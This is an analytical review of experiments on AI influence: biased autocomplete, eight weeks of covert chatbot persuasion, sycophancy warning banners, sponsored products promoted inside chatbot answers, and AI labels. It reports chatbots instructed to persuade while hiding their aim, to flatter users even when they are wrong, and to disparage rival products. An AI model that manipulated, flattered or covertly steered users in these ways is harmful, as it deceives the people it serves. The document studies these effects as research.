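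Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. A chatbot might be right 95% of the time about recipes and train times but strongly favor the user's side when asked about quarrels. A user who has learned from the recipes that it rarely needs checking may also not check what it says about a quarrel, where its answers are worse and she gets no feedback on them. If noticing the AI matters at all, it probably matters most when the subject changes in this way.

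### Whether anyone measured noticing

None of these experiments appears to have measured whether people had the AI in mind while they read its answers. The closest measures were questions about the chatbot's personality and checks that people were paying attention.

| Study | Did it include advice known to be right or wrong? | Nearest thing to a measure of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Ratings of the adviser afterward |
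| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Yes | Which answer the chatbot had given, and a record of pages visited |
| Akbulut and colleagues | In one task | Whether people felt the AI knew them |
| Huo and colleagues | No | How humanlike the presenter seemed |
| Ho and colleagues | No | How humanlike and lifelike AI seemed |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | No | How warm and personalized the assistant seemed |

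The quiz came closest to measuring whether people noticed the AI. People who could say which answer the chatbot had given had evidently read it and knew its source, but they may not have thought, as they read, about how the chatbot might have gone wrong. The record of pages doesn't show whether people noticed the AI either. Some people checked every answer and others never did, but someone who never checks may be well aware of the AI and think it is good at quizzes.

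The prediction that people trust an AI too much because they have stopped noticing it is therefore untested. Huo and colleagues' label was on the screen throughout, but viewers may have stopped noticing it after ten seconds. Ho and colleagues found no change in trust, but this doesn't show that noticing the AI has no effect on trust, because the students may have been just as aware of it at the end of the week as at the start.

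The experiments show that people can misplace their trust even when they know an AI is involved. In Jones and colleagues' work, finding out the right answers helped. This suggests that noticing the AI would improve calibration only if it led people to do something that exposes errors. Even checking doesn't always work. In the quiz, people who consulted another AI tended to score higher, but people who used ordinary web search did not.

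Researchers could test the prediction by giving participants a mix of correct and wrong advice and reminding a random half of them about the AI just before each decision. Suppose that people follow 90% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice without reminders. If those rates fell to 80% and 60% with reminders, people would have become warier but no better at choosing what to believe. If they fell to 88% and 55%, the gap between the two rates would grow from 20 points to 33, which would be good evidence that not noticing the AI had been causing misplaced trust.

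## Whether influence works better when it goes unnoticed

If Susser and colleagues are right, an AI should also sway people more when they aren't thinking about it. Testing this requires measuring both how much people were swayed and what they noticed, which several recent experiments have done. In most of them, people were swayed without realizing which way the AI leaned. So influence can work unnoticed, but to find out whether it works better that way, researchers would have to compare the effect of the same influence when people notice it and when they don't.

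### An assistant that finishes the sentence

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write short essays, many of them with an AI that suggested how to continue. The study followed up *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023). In that experiment, with 1,506 people, an assistant's slanted suggestions about social media changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

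*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two or more experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without AI help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words, which GPT-3.5 generated to favor testing, and could accept one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no suggestions.

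On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views shifted toward the AI's side only among those who had a biased assistant.

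Everyone could see the AI working, because its suggestions appeared as they typed, but most people didn't notice which way it leaned or that it affected them. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that warning people about the bias didn't help either.

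The three-quarters figure is hard to interpret because the comparison group had no assistant to rate, so we don't know how many users of an even-handed assistant would also have called it balanced. People also rated the suggestions after writing. Someone whose opinion has just moved toward the AI's will probably find the AI's position more balanced than before, so the influence may have caused the failure to notice, rather than the reverse.

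The comparison with the list is more relevant to the question because both groups saw the AI's arguments. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the added information doesn't fully explain the influence. One-sidedness may well be easier to recognize in a list, which would fit the prediction. But the two groups also differed in when they saw the arguments and what they did with them.

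Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments fresher in mind. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an AI also stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the AI's, which may contribute to the change in their opinions. All of this could happen to a writer who knew exactly which view the assistant favored.

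In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their views shifted too. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on putting the AI's exact words into an essay. But these people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they aren't a random sample, and some may have paraphrased what they refused.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest test. The researchers built their own chatbot service and paid registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. One group's chatbot argued against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject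 came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Each user in one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote by users on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. At first sight, this suggests that influence worked better when people could see it.

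Users who received the covert argument showed slight signs of noticing it. They rated the service 0.128 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them, and 0.120 higher on seeming biased, than users of the ordinary chatbot did. If the ratings follow a normal curve and users from the two groups were paired at random, the user who received the covert argument would give the higher persuasion rating in about 54% of pairs. After the overt chat, the difference was 1.55 standard deviations, or about 86% of pairs. All the users knew they were talking to an AI in a study and might see persuasive material, but most apparently didn't notice that this chatbot was trying to persuade them on this subject.

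But the covert group also read less about basic income than the overt group. Five weeks in, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics to talk about. Even so, 40% never saw a mention. Users whose chatbot favored basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot opposed it had 1.8. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Multiplying the covert group's figures gives roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks, less than the overt group read in one sitting.

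Velez and colleagues corrected for the people whom the argument never reached. Being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of users who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the assignment made no difference to anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the overt effect. Extra mentions didn't seem to help either. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be too weak to have much effect, even when repeated.

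Timing also favored the overt chat. Its users answered questions about basic income immediately before and after it, so they had just read the argument and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Users in the covert group might have read the chatbot's last mention of basic income weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had given the chatbot an opportunity to mention basic income in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these users aren't a random sample.

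A smaller test within the same project separates the effect of openness from that of the amount of discussion slightly better. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favorable view and others a balanced one. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert argument on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The chatbot's instructions were similar to the covert ones, but this time everyone discussed the subject. People may be easier to persuade about social media, but the result suggests that much of the tenfold gap came from how much people discussed the issue rather than how openly the chatbot argued.

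### Learning a machine's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, hid the AI's existence from some people while giving them the same kind of answers. They first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

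New participants then judged faces, saw somebody else's answer and could change their own. The researchers varied whether that answer came from the network or from another person, and also what they told participants about its source. This is how often people switched when the other answer disagreed with theirs:

| Where the answers came from | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
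|---|---|---|
| The network | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Other people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People who didn't know the network was involved switched about half as often and picked up less of its bias. Before seeing each answer, participants who knew the answers came from an AI called about 51% of faces "more sad" in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Among those who took the network for a person, the share rose from about 51% to 55%.

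Hiding the AI made its influence weaker here, probably because people expect a machine to be good at this kind of task. They might expect less of it on family quarrels, and believing that a person is answering is different from not thinking about the source at all. Boissin and others, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human.

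In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested whether people notice an AI's effect on them. They had 120 people estimate what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Participants worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that made random errors. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Their estimates still rose by about two points with the biased algorithm and became more accurate with the accurate one.

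The biased and accurate algorithms had equally large effects by two different calculations, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Some may have taken "influenced" to mean "helped". This is still better evidence that people miss an AI's effect than the denials in the writing study, because the researchers also measured the effect itself. Glickman and Sharot also say that being unaware of the AI's influence makes people more susceptible to it. The dot experiment can't show this, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be made aware of the influence.

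### Flattery that people like

The *Science* study of flattering chatbots that Tappin discusses (Cheng et al., 2026) raises the same problem. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than people who talked to the other version.

Many of the people who trusted the flattering chatbot more probably didn't recognize the flattery, since it would be odd to trust a chatbot more after recognizing that it was flattering you. But people can enjoy flattery they have seen through, and a trust rating doesn't show whether they saw through it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Telling people about the flattery lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and the label should have changed nothing if everybody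 had already allowed for the flattery. The drop was small, though, so either many people had already suspected the flattery or many didn't take the label in.

### Search results and feeds

Researchers studied unnoticed influence in search engines well before chatbots. *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants looked up election candidates on a mock search engine. Every group could open the same web pages, but the order favored one candidate or another. The biased orders shifted voting preferences by 20% or more. By moving a result that favored the other candidate near the top, the researchers could disguise the bias so well that participants showed no awareness of it.

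Epstein has said that the few people who noticed a biased ranking moved even further in its direction than those who didn't. If noticing protected people, we would expect them to move less. But their larger shift doesn't show that noticing made things worse, because those who read the results most carefully may have been both the most likely to spot the bias and the most exposed to it.

Researchers can now reorder a social media feed without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that did this for ten days on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Feelings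 toward the other party changed by a little more than two points on a 100-point scale.

The participants had installed the extension themselves, so they knew that something other than X could be affecting what they saw. It was harder to tell how the extension had changed their feed, because a feed made calmer looks much like an ordinary feed in a calm week. The experiment compared groups that read different posts, so it couldn't show whether noticing the change would have weakened the posts' effect, even if nobody noticed it.

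### Advertising inside chatbot answers

Google first showed ads in AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began its ad pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). By October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026) had analyzed on a large scale who sees the ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions. Ads separate from the answer are fairly easy to recognize. Researchers have concentrated on the harder case, in which the chatbot promotes a product in the answer itself.

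In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter. In some groups, the chatbot worked products into its answers an average of nearly eight times per conversation. Between 67% and 88% of people in those groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed the icon.

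That experiment had about 30 people in each group, so small differences mean little, and it measured opinions of the chatbot rather than purchases. Two years later, Tang and Shin (2026) wrote about the work in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, saying that chatbots could easily manipulate people through covert advertising. The detection results are better evidence that people miss the ads than that the ads manipulate them.

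Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, also measured choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so without any steering, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied how hard the chatbot promoted the sponsored books. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favored. The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were sponsored, with zero for people who reported no bias.

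| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% did when it hid its aim. The published scores imply that about 10% of people given neutral descriptions also reported bias. Treating those reports as false alarms gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.54 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. Both are slight underestimates, because the neutral chatbot did put sponsored books first. Most people never suspected anything, but those who reported bias usually knew where it was. When the chatbot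 persuaded openly, they were right about 80% of the books they named.

Much of the chatbots' influence came from disparaging the alternatives. They raised doubts about the other books or described them in a flat line, while sponsored books got 67 more words on average. Users more often chose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this hedging. A reader looking for a sales pitch could easily miss it, since a lukewarm remark about a rival book looks like honest criticism.

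The hidden version persuaded fewer people than the open one, which again seems to contradict the prediction that hidden influence works better. But the chatbot hid its aim by personalizing less and treating the other books more fairly. When Salvi and colleagues controlled for such differences in the text, the 20.5-point gap between the versions shrank to 1.7 points. So a seller who wants to stay unnoticed may have to persuade less forcefully, but this doesn't show how noticing would change the effect of the same attempt at persuasion.

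### More noticing, same message

The version with labels comes closer to testing whether noticing matters, because the warning and labels about doubled the detection score while the chatbot's persuasive techniques stayed nearly the same. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points. That drop was not statistically significant, but this does not show that noticing makes no difference.

The numbers don't support that conclusion, because the labels left most people as unaware as before. Suppose the labels worked only by making people notice, and treat the detection score as the share who did. Dividing the fall in sponsored choices by the rise in noticing, as Velez and colleagues did for exposure, gives the effect on those whom the labels caused to notice:

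5.7 / (35.1 − 17.9) ≈ 0.33

On these assumptions, noticing made people 33 percentage points less likely to pick a sponsored book. If they were otherwise typical, their rate would have fallen from 61% to about 28%, not far above chance. The estimate is very uncertain because the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a 12-point fall in sponsored choices to a 1-point rise, so noticing could have given complete protection or none. The researchers would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group to reliably detect a true fall of 5.7 points, but they had about 400. They also tested the labeled version about two weeks after the unlabeled one, on different recruits.

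After the experiment, but before learning its purpose, roughly a third of people chose to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group. The conversations were over, so the message couldn't have changed. Learning about the steering evidently made some people value their choice less, though most who had kept the book kept it again. The share fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that the labels hadn't made the chatbot's aim clear to them.

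*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) has a stricter design, with about 500 people in each of three groups. One group saw no notice, one saw a label saying they were talking to an AI, and one learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them. The chatbot had no information about a user's group, so it couldn't adjust. Disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion, according to the paper's subtitle. This is the best evidence here that knowing an AI is steering them can protect people.

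People who learned of the chatbot's intent sent more messages, and so got more replies. A chatbot that follows the same instructions for everyone will still write different things to users who behave differently. The notice also changed what people knew, as well as what they had in mind. The check on whether it worked was a memory question, and 79.1% recalled the notice about intent. These answers call for caution, because 29.5% of the people who had seen no notice reported seeing an AI label.

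| Study | What mostly went unnoticed | What differed between groups | Was the message the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Direction and effect | Suggestions, a list of arguments or no help | Similar arguments in the first two |
| Velez and colleagues | Direction | Covert remarks or one overt argument | No, far fewer words in the covert group |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Existence, for those told it was a person | What people believed about the source | Yes, for the network's answers |
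| Cheng and colleagues | Probably direction | Flattering or non-flattering chatbot | No |
| Epstein and Robertson | Direction | Order of search results | Same pages, different order |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Direction was hard to see | Hostile posts moved up or down | No |
| Salvi and colleagues, labels | Direction, for most people | Warning and labels or none | Nearly |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden aim | Direction | Open or hidden persuasion | No, the hidden version held back |
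| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Intent, for those not told | No notice, AI label or notice of intent | Same instructions, different conversations |

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only whether people have the AI in mind. Researchers made people more aware of it by telling them something new. To test the effect of awareness alone, researchers could tell everyone the same thing at the start and later remind only some of them.

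The bookshop would suit this experiment well, because the sponsored books are chosen at random. Before starting, all participants would read that the chatbot earns money by promoting certain books. They would then chat with it freely. After its last message, and just before choosing a book, a random half would have to answer a question such as "How might the shop's income have affected these recommendations?" The other half would answer an equally long question about the size of the text. Because the questions come after the chat, they couldn't affect what the chatbot wrote, so both groups would have read the same sort of messages.

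Half of each group should have a chatbot that describes every book neutrally. Otherwise the reminder might seem to weaken the chatbot's influence when it had only put people off books near the top of the list. The researchers would measure influence as the gap in sponsored choices between the persuasive and neutral chatbots:

| Invented results | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Influence |
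|---|---|---|---|
| Not reminded | 60% | 22% | 38 points |
| Reminded | 45% | 21% | 24 points |

In this example, the reminder removes 14 points of influence. To interpret that result, researchers would need to know how many people the reminder caused to notice the promotion. They could stop a few hundred extra participants at the moment of choice, ask what was on their minds, and leave their choices out of the analysis. If the reminder raised the share thinking about the promotion from 10% to 80%, it would have reduced influence by an average of 20 points (14 / 0.70) among the people it caused to notice. With four groups of about 650 people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 10 points of influence.

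Researchers could remind another group only that an AI wrote the recommendations. If that did nothing while the reminder about money worked, people would need to have in mind which way the AI is steering them, not just that an AI is involved. If neither reminder worked even though people were clearly thinking about the promotion, that would be good evidence that noticing the influence changes little.

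People who are aware of the steering still need a way to counter it. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request from the user can defeat sponsored recommendations. Across ten open-source models, the most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47. Participants should therefore be able to go back and question the chatbot, but only in a separate version of the experiment, because their conversations would then differ again.

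The reminder's timing also affects what the experiment tests. A question just before the choice tests whether people can discount a recommendation they have already absorbed. To test whether people can resist it while reading, researchers would have to give the reminder earlier and write the recommendations in advance so that users' replies couldn't change them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which studies chatbots that secretly receive people's heart rate and pupil size, shows why each person should get only one version. Its participants had to start with the conversations in which they were unaware, because they couldn't become unaware again, so any effect of awareness can't be separated from the effect of practice.

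For a feed, researchers could show everybody the same videos in the same order, with either a reminder about the ranking or an unrelated message between some of them. That would be simpler than fixing a conversation, but an hour of videos may be too short to change anyone's views. A month-long study would have to repeat the reminder many times, and people might stop noticing that too.

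## Experiments on AI labels and warnings

People can ignore a notice, and even one they read may not protect them. Suppose a banner above the chat had warned the woman who quarreled with her sister that the chatbot tends to take the user's side. It would protect her only if she got through five steps:

1. She sees the banner.
2. She understands that the chatbot might call her reasonable when she wasn't.
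3. She still has this in mind when the chatbot tells her that her sister overreacted.
4. She thinks the warning applies to her, and not only to people who really are in the wrong.
5. She discounts the chatbot's answer by about the right amount.

A notice can lose people at every step. Suppose 60% of users see it, 80% of those understand it, and half of the people who reach each remaining step get through it. The share it protects is

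0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06

or 6% of users. If the notice weakened the AI's influence on those people by half a standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, which almost no experiment could detect.

It is particularly hard for a user to discount a chatbot's flattery by the right amount, because she doesn't know what an even-handed chatbot would have told her. If the AI is telling the truth, there is nothing to discount. Discounting too little leaves most of the flattery's effect in place, and discounting too much makes her doubt herself for no good reason.

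### Labels on advertisements

Advertising research has measured how often people miss a notice. Some news sites publish paid articles that look like journalism, with a small label. In a University of Georgia eye-tracking experiment, 40% of readers noticed a label at the top of the page, 60% noticed one at the bottom, and 90% noticed one in an outlined box in the middle, according to Netimperative. Readers were also seven times more likely to identify the article as paid content when it was labeled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was labeled "brand voice" or "presented by".

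Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) point out that many people who do see the word "sponsored" don't realize it means paid advertising. Truth in Advertising describes a study of 800 Americans in which fewer than 10% recognized a labeled article as commercial. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, teenagers on social media did much better, perhaps because they expect ads there. With full disclosure, 80% recognized an ad, compared with 65% of those who saw no disclosure, so the label made the difference for only about 15 in 100.

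For *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 students to imagine a university chatbot that gave advice on stress and sleep. Half of them read a warning that it couldn't replace diagnosis, therapy or emergency help, and they scored almost one standard deviation higher than the other half on awareness of its limits. But they answered right after reading the warning and never used the chatbot, so the result shows only that they understood the warning.

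### A banner above the chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested banners on people in much the same position as the woman. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their actions as justified. A control group saw no banner. The others had one of three above the chat throughout the conversation:

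- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery warning:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery and harm warning:** the same, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
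|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How right people felt | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

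The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure, as we would expect if people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Both flattery warnings made people think less of the chatbot. Those changes were statistically significant, but none of the changes in the last two rows were. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI without reducing its influence, and so may give "a false sense of protection".

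The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict than for how right people felt. How right people felt dropped by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.11 drop in how objective the chatbot seemed, although only the second drop was statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15. They couldn't do so for how right people felt, because the 95% intervals for the two flattery warnings reached drops of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair the conflict, the interval for the longest warning ended at an improvement of 0.09, which met their standard.

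These figures also average over everyone who had the banner on their screen. If only half took it in, an overall drop of 0.09 would mean a drop of 0.18 among those who did. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's effect such a drop would undo. The warnings probably helped a little or not at all.

The paper suggests several reasons why people might trust the chatbot less but still be swayed by it. A warning may affect how people judge a chatbot when they stop to think about it, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The ratings fit this explanation, because none of the banners reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that one is flattering them. Or a warning may lead people to rely on the chatbot more by making them feel that they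 understand how it works.

The experiment didn't test these explanations against each other. The explanation that users think the warning applies to other people seems especially likely in a quarrel. A woman who is sure that her sister was unreasonable can read "even when you are wrong", agree that this must be a problem for some users, and carry on.

### Warnings to writers

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about biased autocomplete either before or after they wrote, and neither warning worked. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because similar warnings and debriefings can protect people against misinformation.

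The failure of the later warning is more informative. People warned before writing may have stopped thinking about the warning by the time the suggestions appeared. But people warned afterwards had little time to forget it before giving their opinions, so forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. They had also already written an essay, and distrusting the assistant wouldn't make the essay's arguments any less convincing.

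### Who people think is writing

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw the message labeled as written by an expert AI model, others saw it labeled as written by a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it.

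The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label moved support 0.11 points more than messages without a label, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label probably didn't reduce persuasion by more than about 18% (1.73 / 9.74).

These people saw the label and believed it, but may not have considered it a reason to discount the message. The label "expert AI model" is as much a recommendation as a disclosure, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. The data are also from 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

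Mistaking an AI for a person doesn't always make people easier to persuade. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two introductions. When asked about the "expert" afterwards, 45% of that group wrote about a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell.

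*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found a clear difference. Its 554 participants all had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Those who knew they were discussing a COVID conspiracy theory with an AI became 7 points less confident in the theory. Those who believed they were talking to a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker became about 13 points less confident, although they were talking to the same model. This second group also rated their partner as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots, particularly on health.

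Part of this gap may exist because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and who may have been the hardest to persuade. If those 87 had changed their minds only as much as people who knew about the AI, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. That is still a large difference, so an AI label can sometimes weaken an AI's influence on people who would otherwise think it was a person. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, by contrast, people followed the network less when they thought it was human.

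An AI label can also change only people's opinion of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a study in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent when they learned that an AI had written it, but were just as willing to use or share the advice.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

The best evidence that a warning can work comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The intervention is a single paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

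People who read the warning paragraph first changed their views 48% less than those who didn't, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. The warning prevented a shift of about two points on a 100-point scale. Some people may have reported less change because the warning hinted at what the experiment was about. But the reduction was similar across models and subjects, and the two experiments together are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

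*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson on 274 people. Half played the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the answers that would earn the highest reward. The other half watched a video about the history of AI. Afterwards, a chatbot asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money from them without stating a cause, or helped them book a hotel while marking some hotels as "Featured".

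The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the role-play group than in the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would have been. The interval is wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Persuasion also fell somewhat in the charity task, so the role-play may have made people less receptive to a worthy request as well as a bad one.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson didn't reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

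Trust ratings are also a poor guide to influence in these experiments. The flattery warnings lowered trust without reliably reducing influence, while Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced influence without significantly affecting trust. However, Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in AI in general, not in the chatbot people had just used. In Fan and colleagues' hotel task, the role-play group rated the chatbot as more ethical than the video group did, even though the role-play group chose its featured hotel less often.

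### Does it help to name the direction?

If influence is hidden mainly when people don't notice its direction, telling them which way an AI leans should protect them better than telling them that an AI is involved. The strongest support for this comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the view most economists hold.

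In an experiment reported in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, some people first read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. This made almost no difference to persuasion (0.017 standard deviations). Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, which cut persuasion by 23%. The reduction was 28% when the researchers added details of OpenAI chief Sam Altman's political ties and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

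However, people don't seem to have used the direction given in the warning to correct for the bias. The warning described a partisan bias, while ChatGPT argued for whatever economists favor. A Republican who supported rent control could read that ChatGPT leaned left and then see it argue against rent control, which is not a typical left-wing position. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's own party. More likely, people saw ChatGPT as an opponent and resisted it. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

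The strongest warning also led people to resist good information, which harmed them if the economists were right. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

Orchinik and Rand tested more directly whether a warning works better when it says which answer the AI will push. In their second experiment, some people read the general warning and others read the same warning with a sentence naming that answer. The general warning reduced the change in views by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86).

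This counts against the idea that direction matters most, but it isn't decisive. The AI nearly always argued against the opinion people had just given, so they could tell which way it leaned from its first reply, and the extra sentence told them very little. The comparison is also imprecise. Its margin of error, calculated from the published test, is about three points either way, which is roughly the size of the warning's whole effect.

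The flattery warnings are a more serious problem for the idea because they named the direction and still had little effect. This may be because people find it easier to resist an AI that disagrees with them. Someone can discount an AI's political arguments and keep her original opinion, but to discount a chatbot that sided with her against her sister, she has to admit that she may have been wrong.

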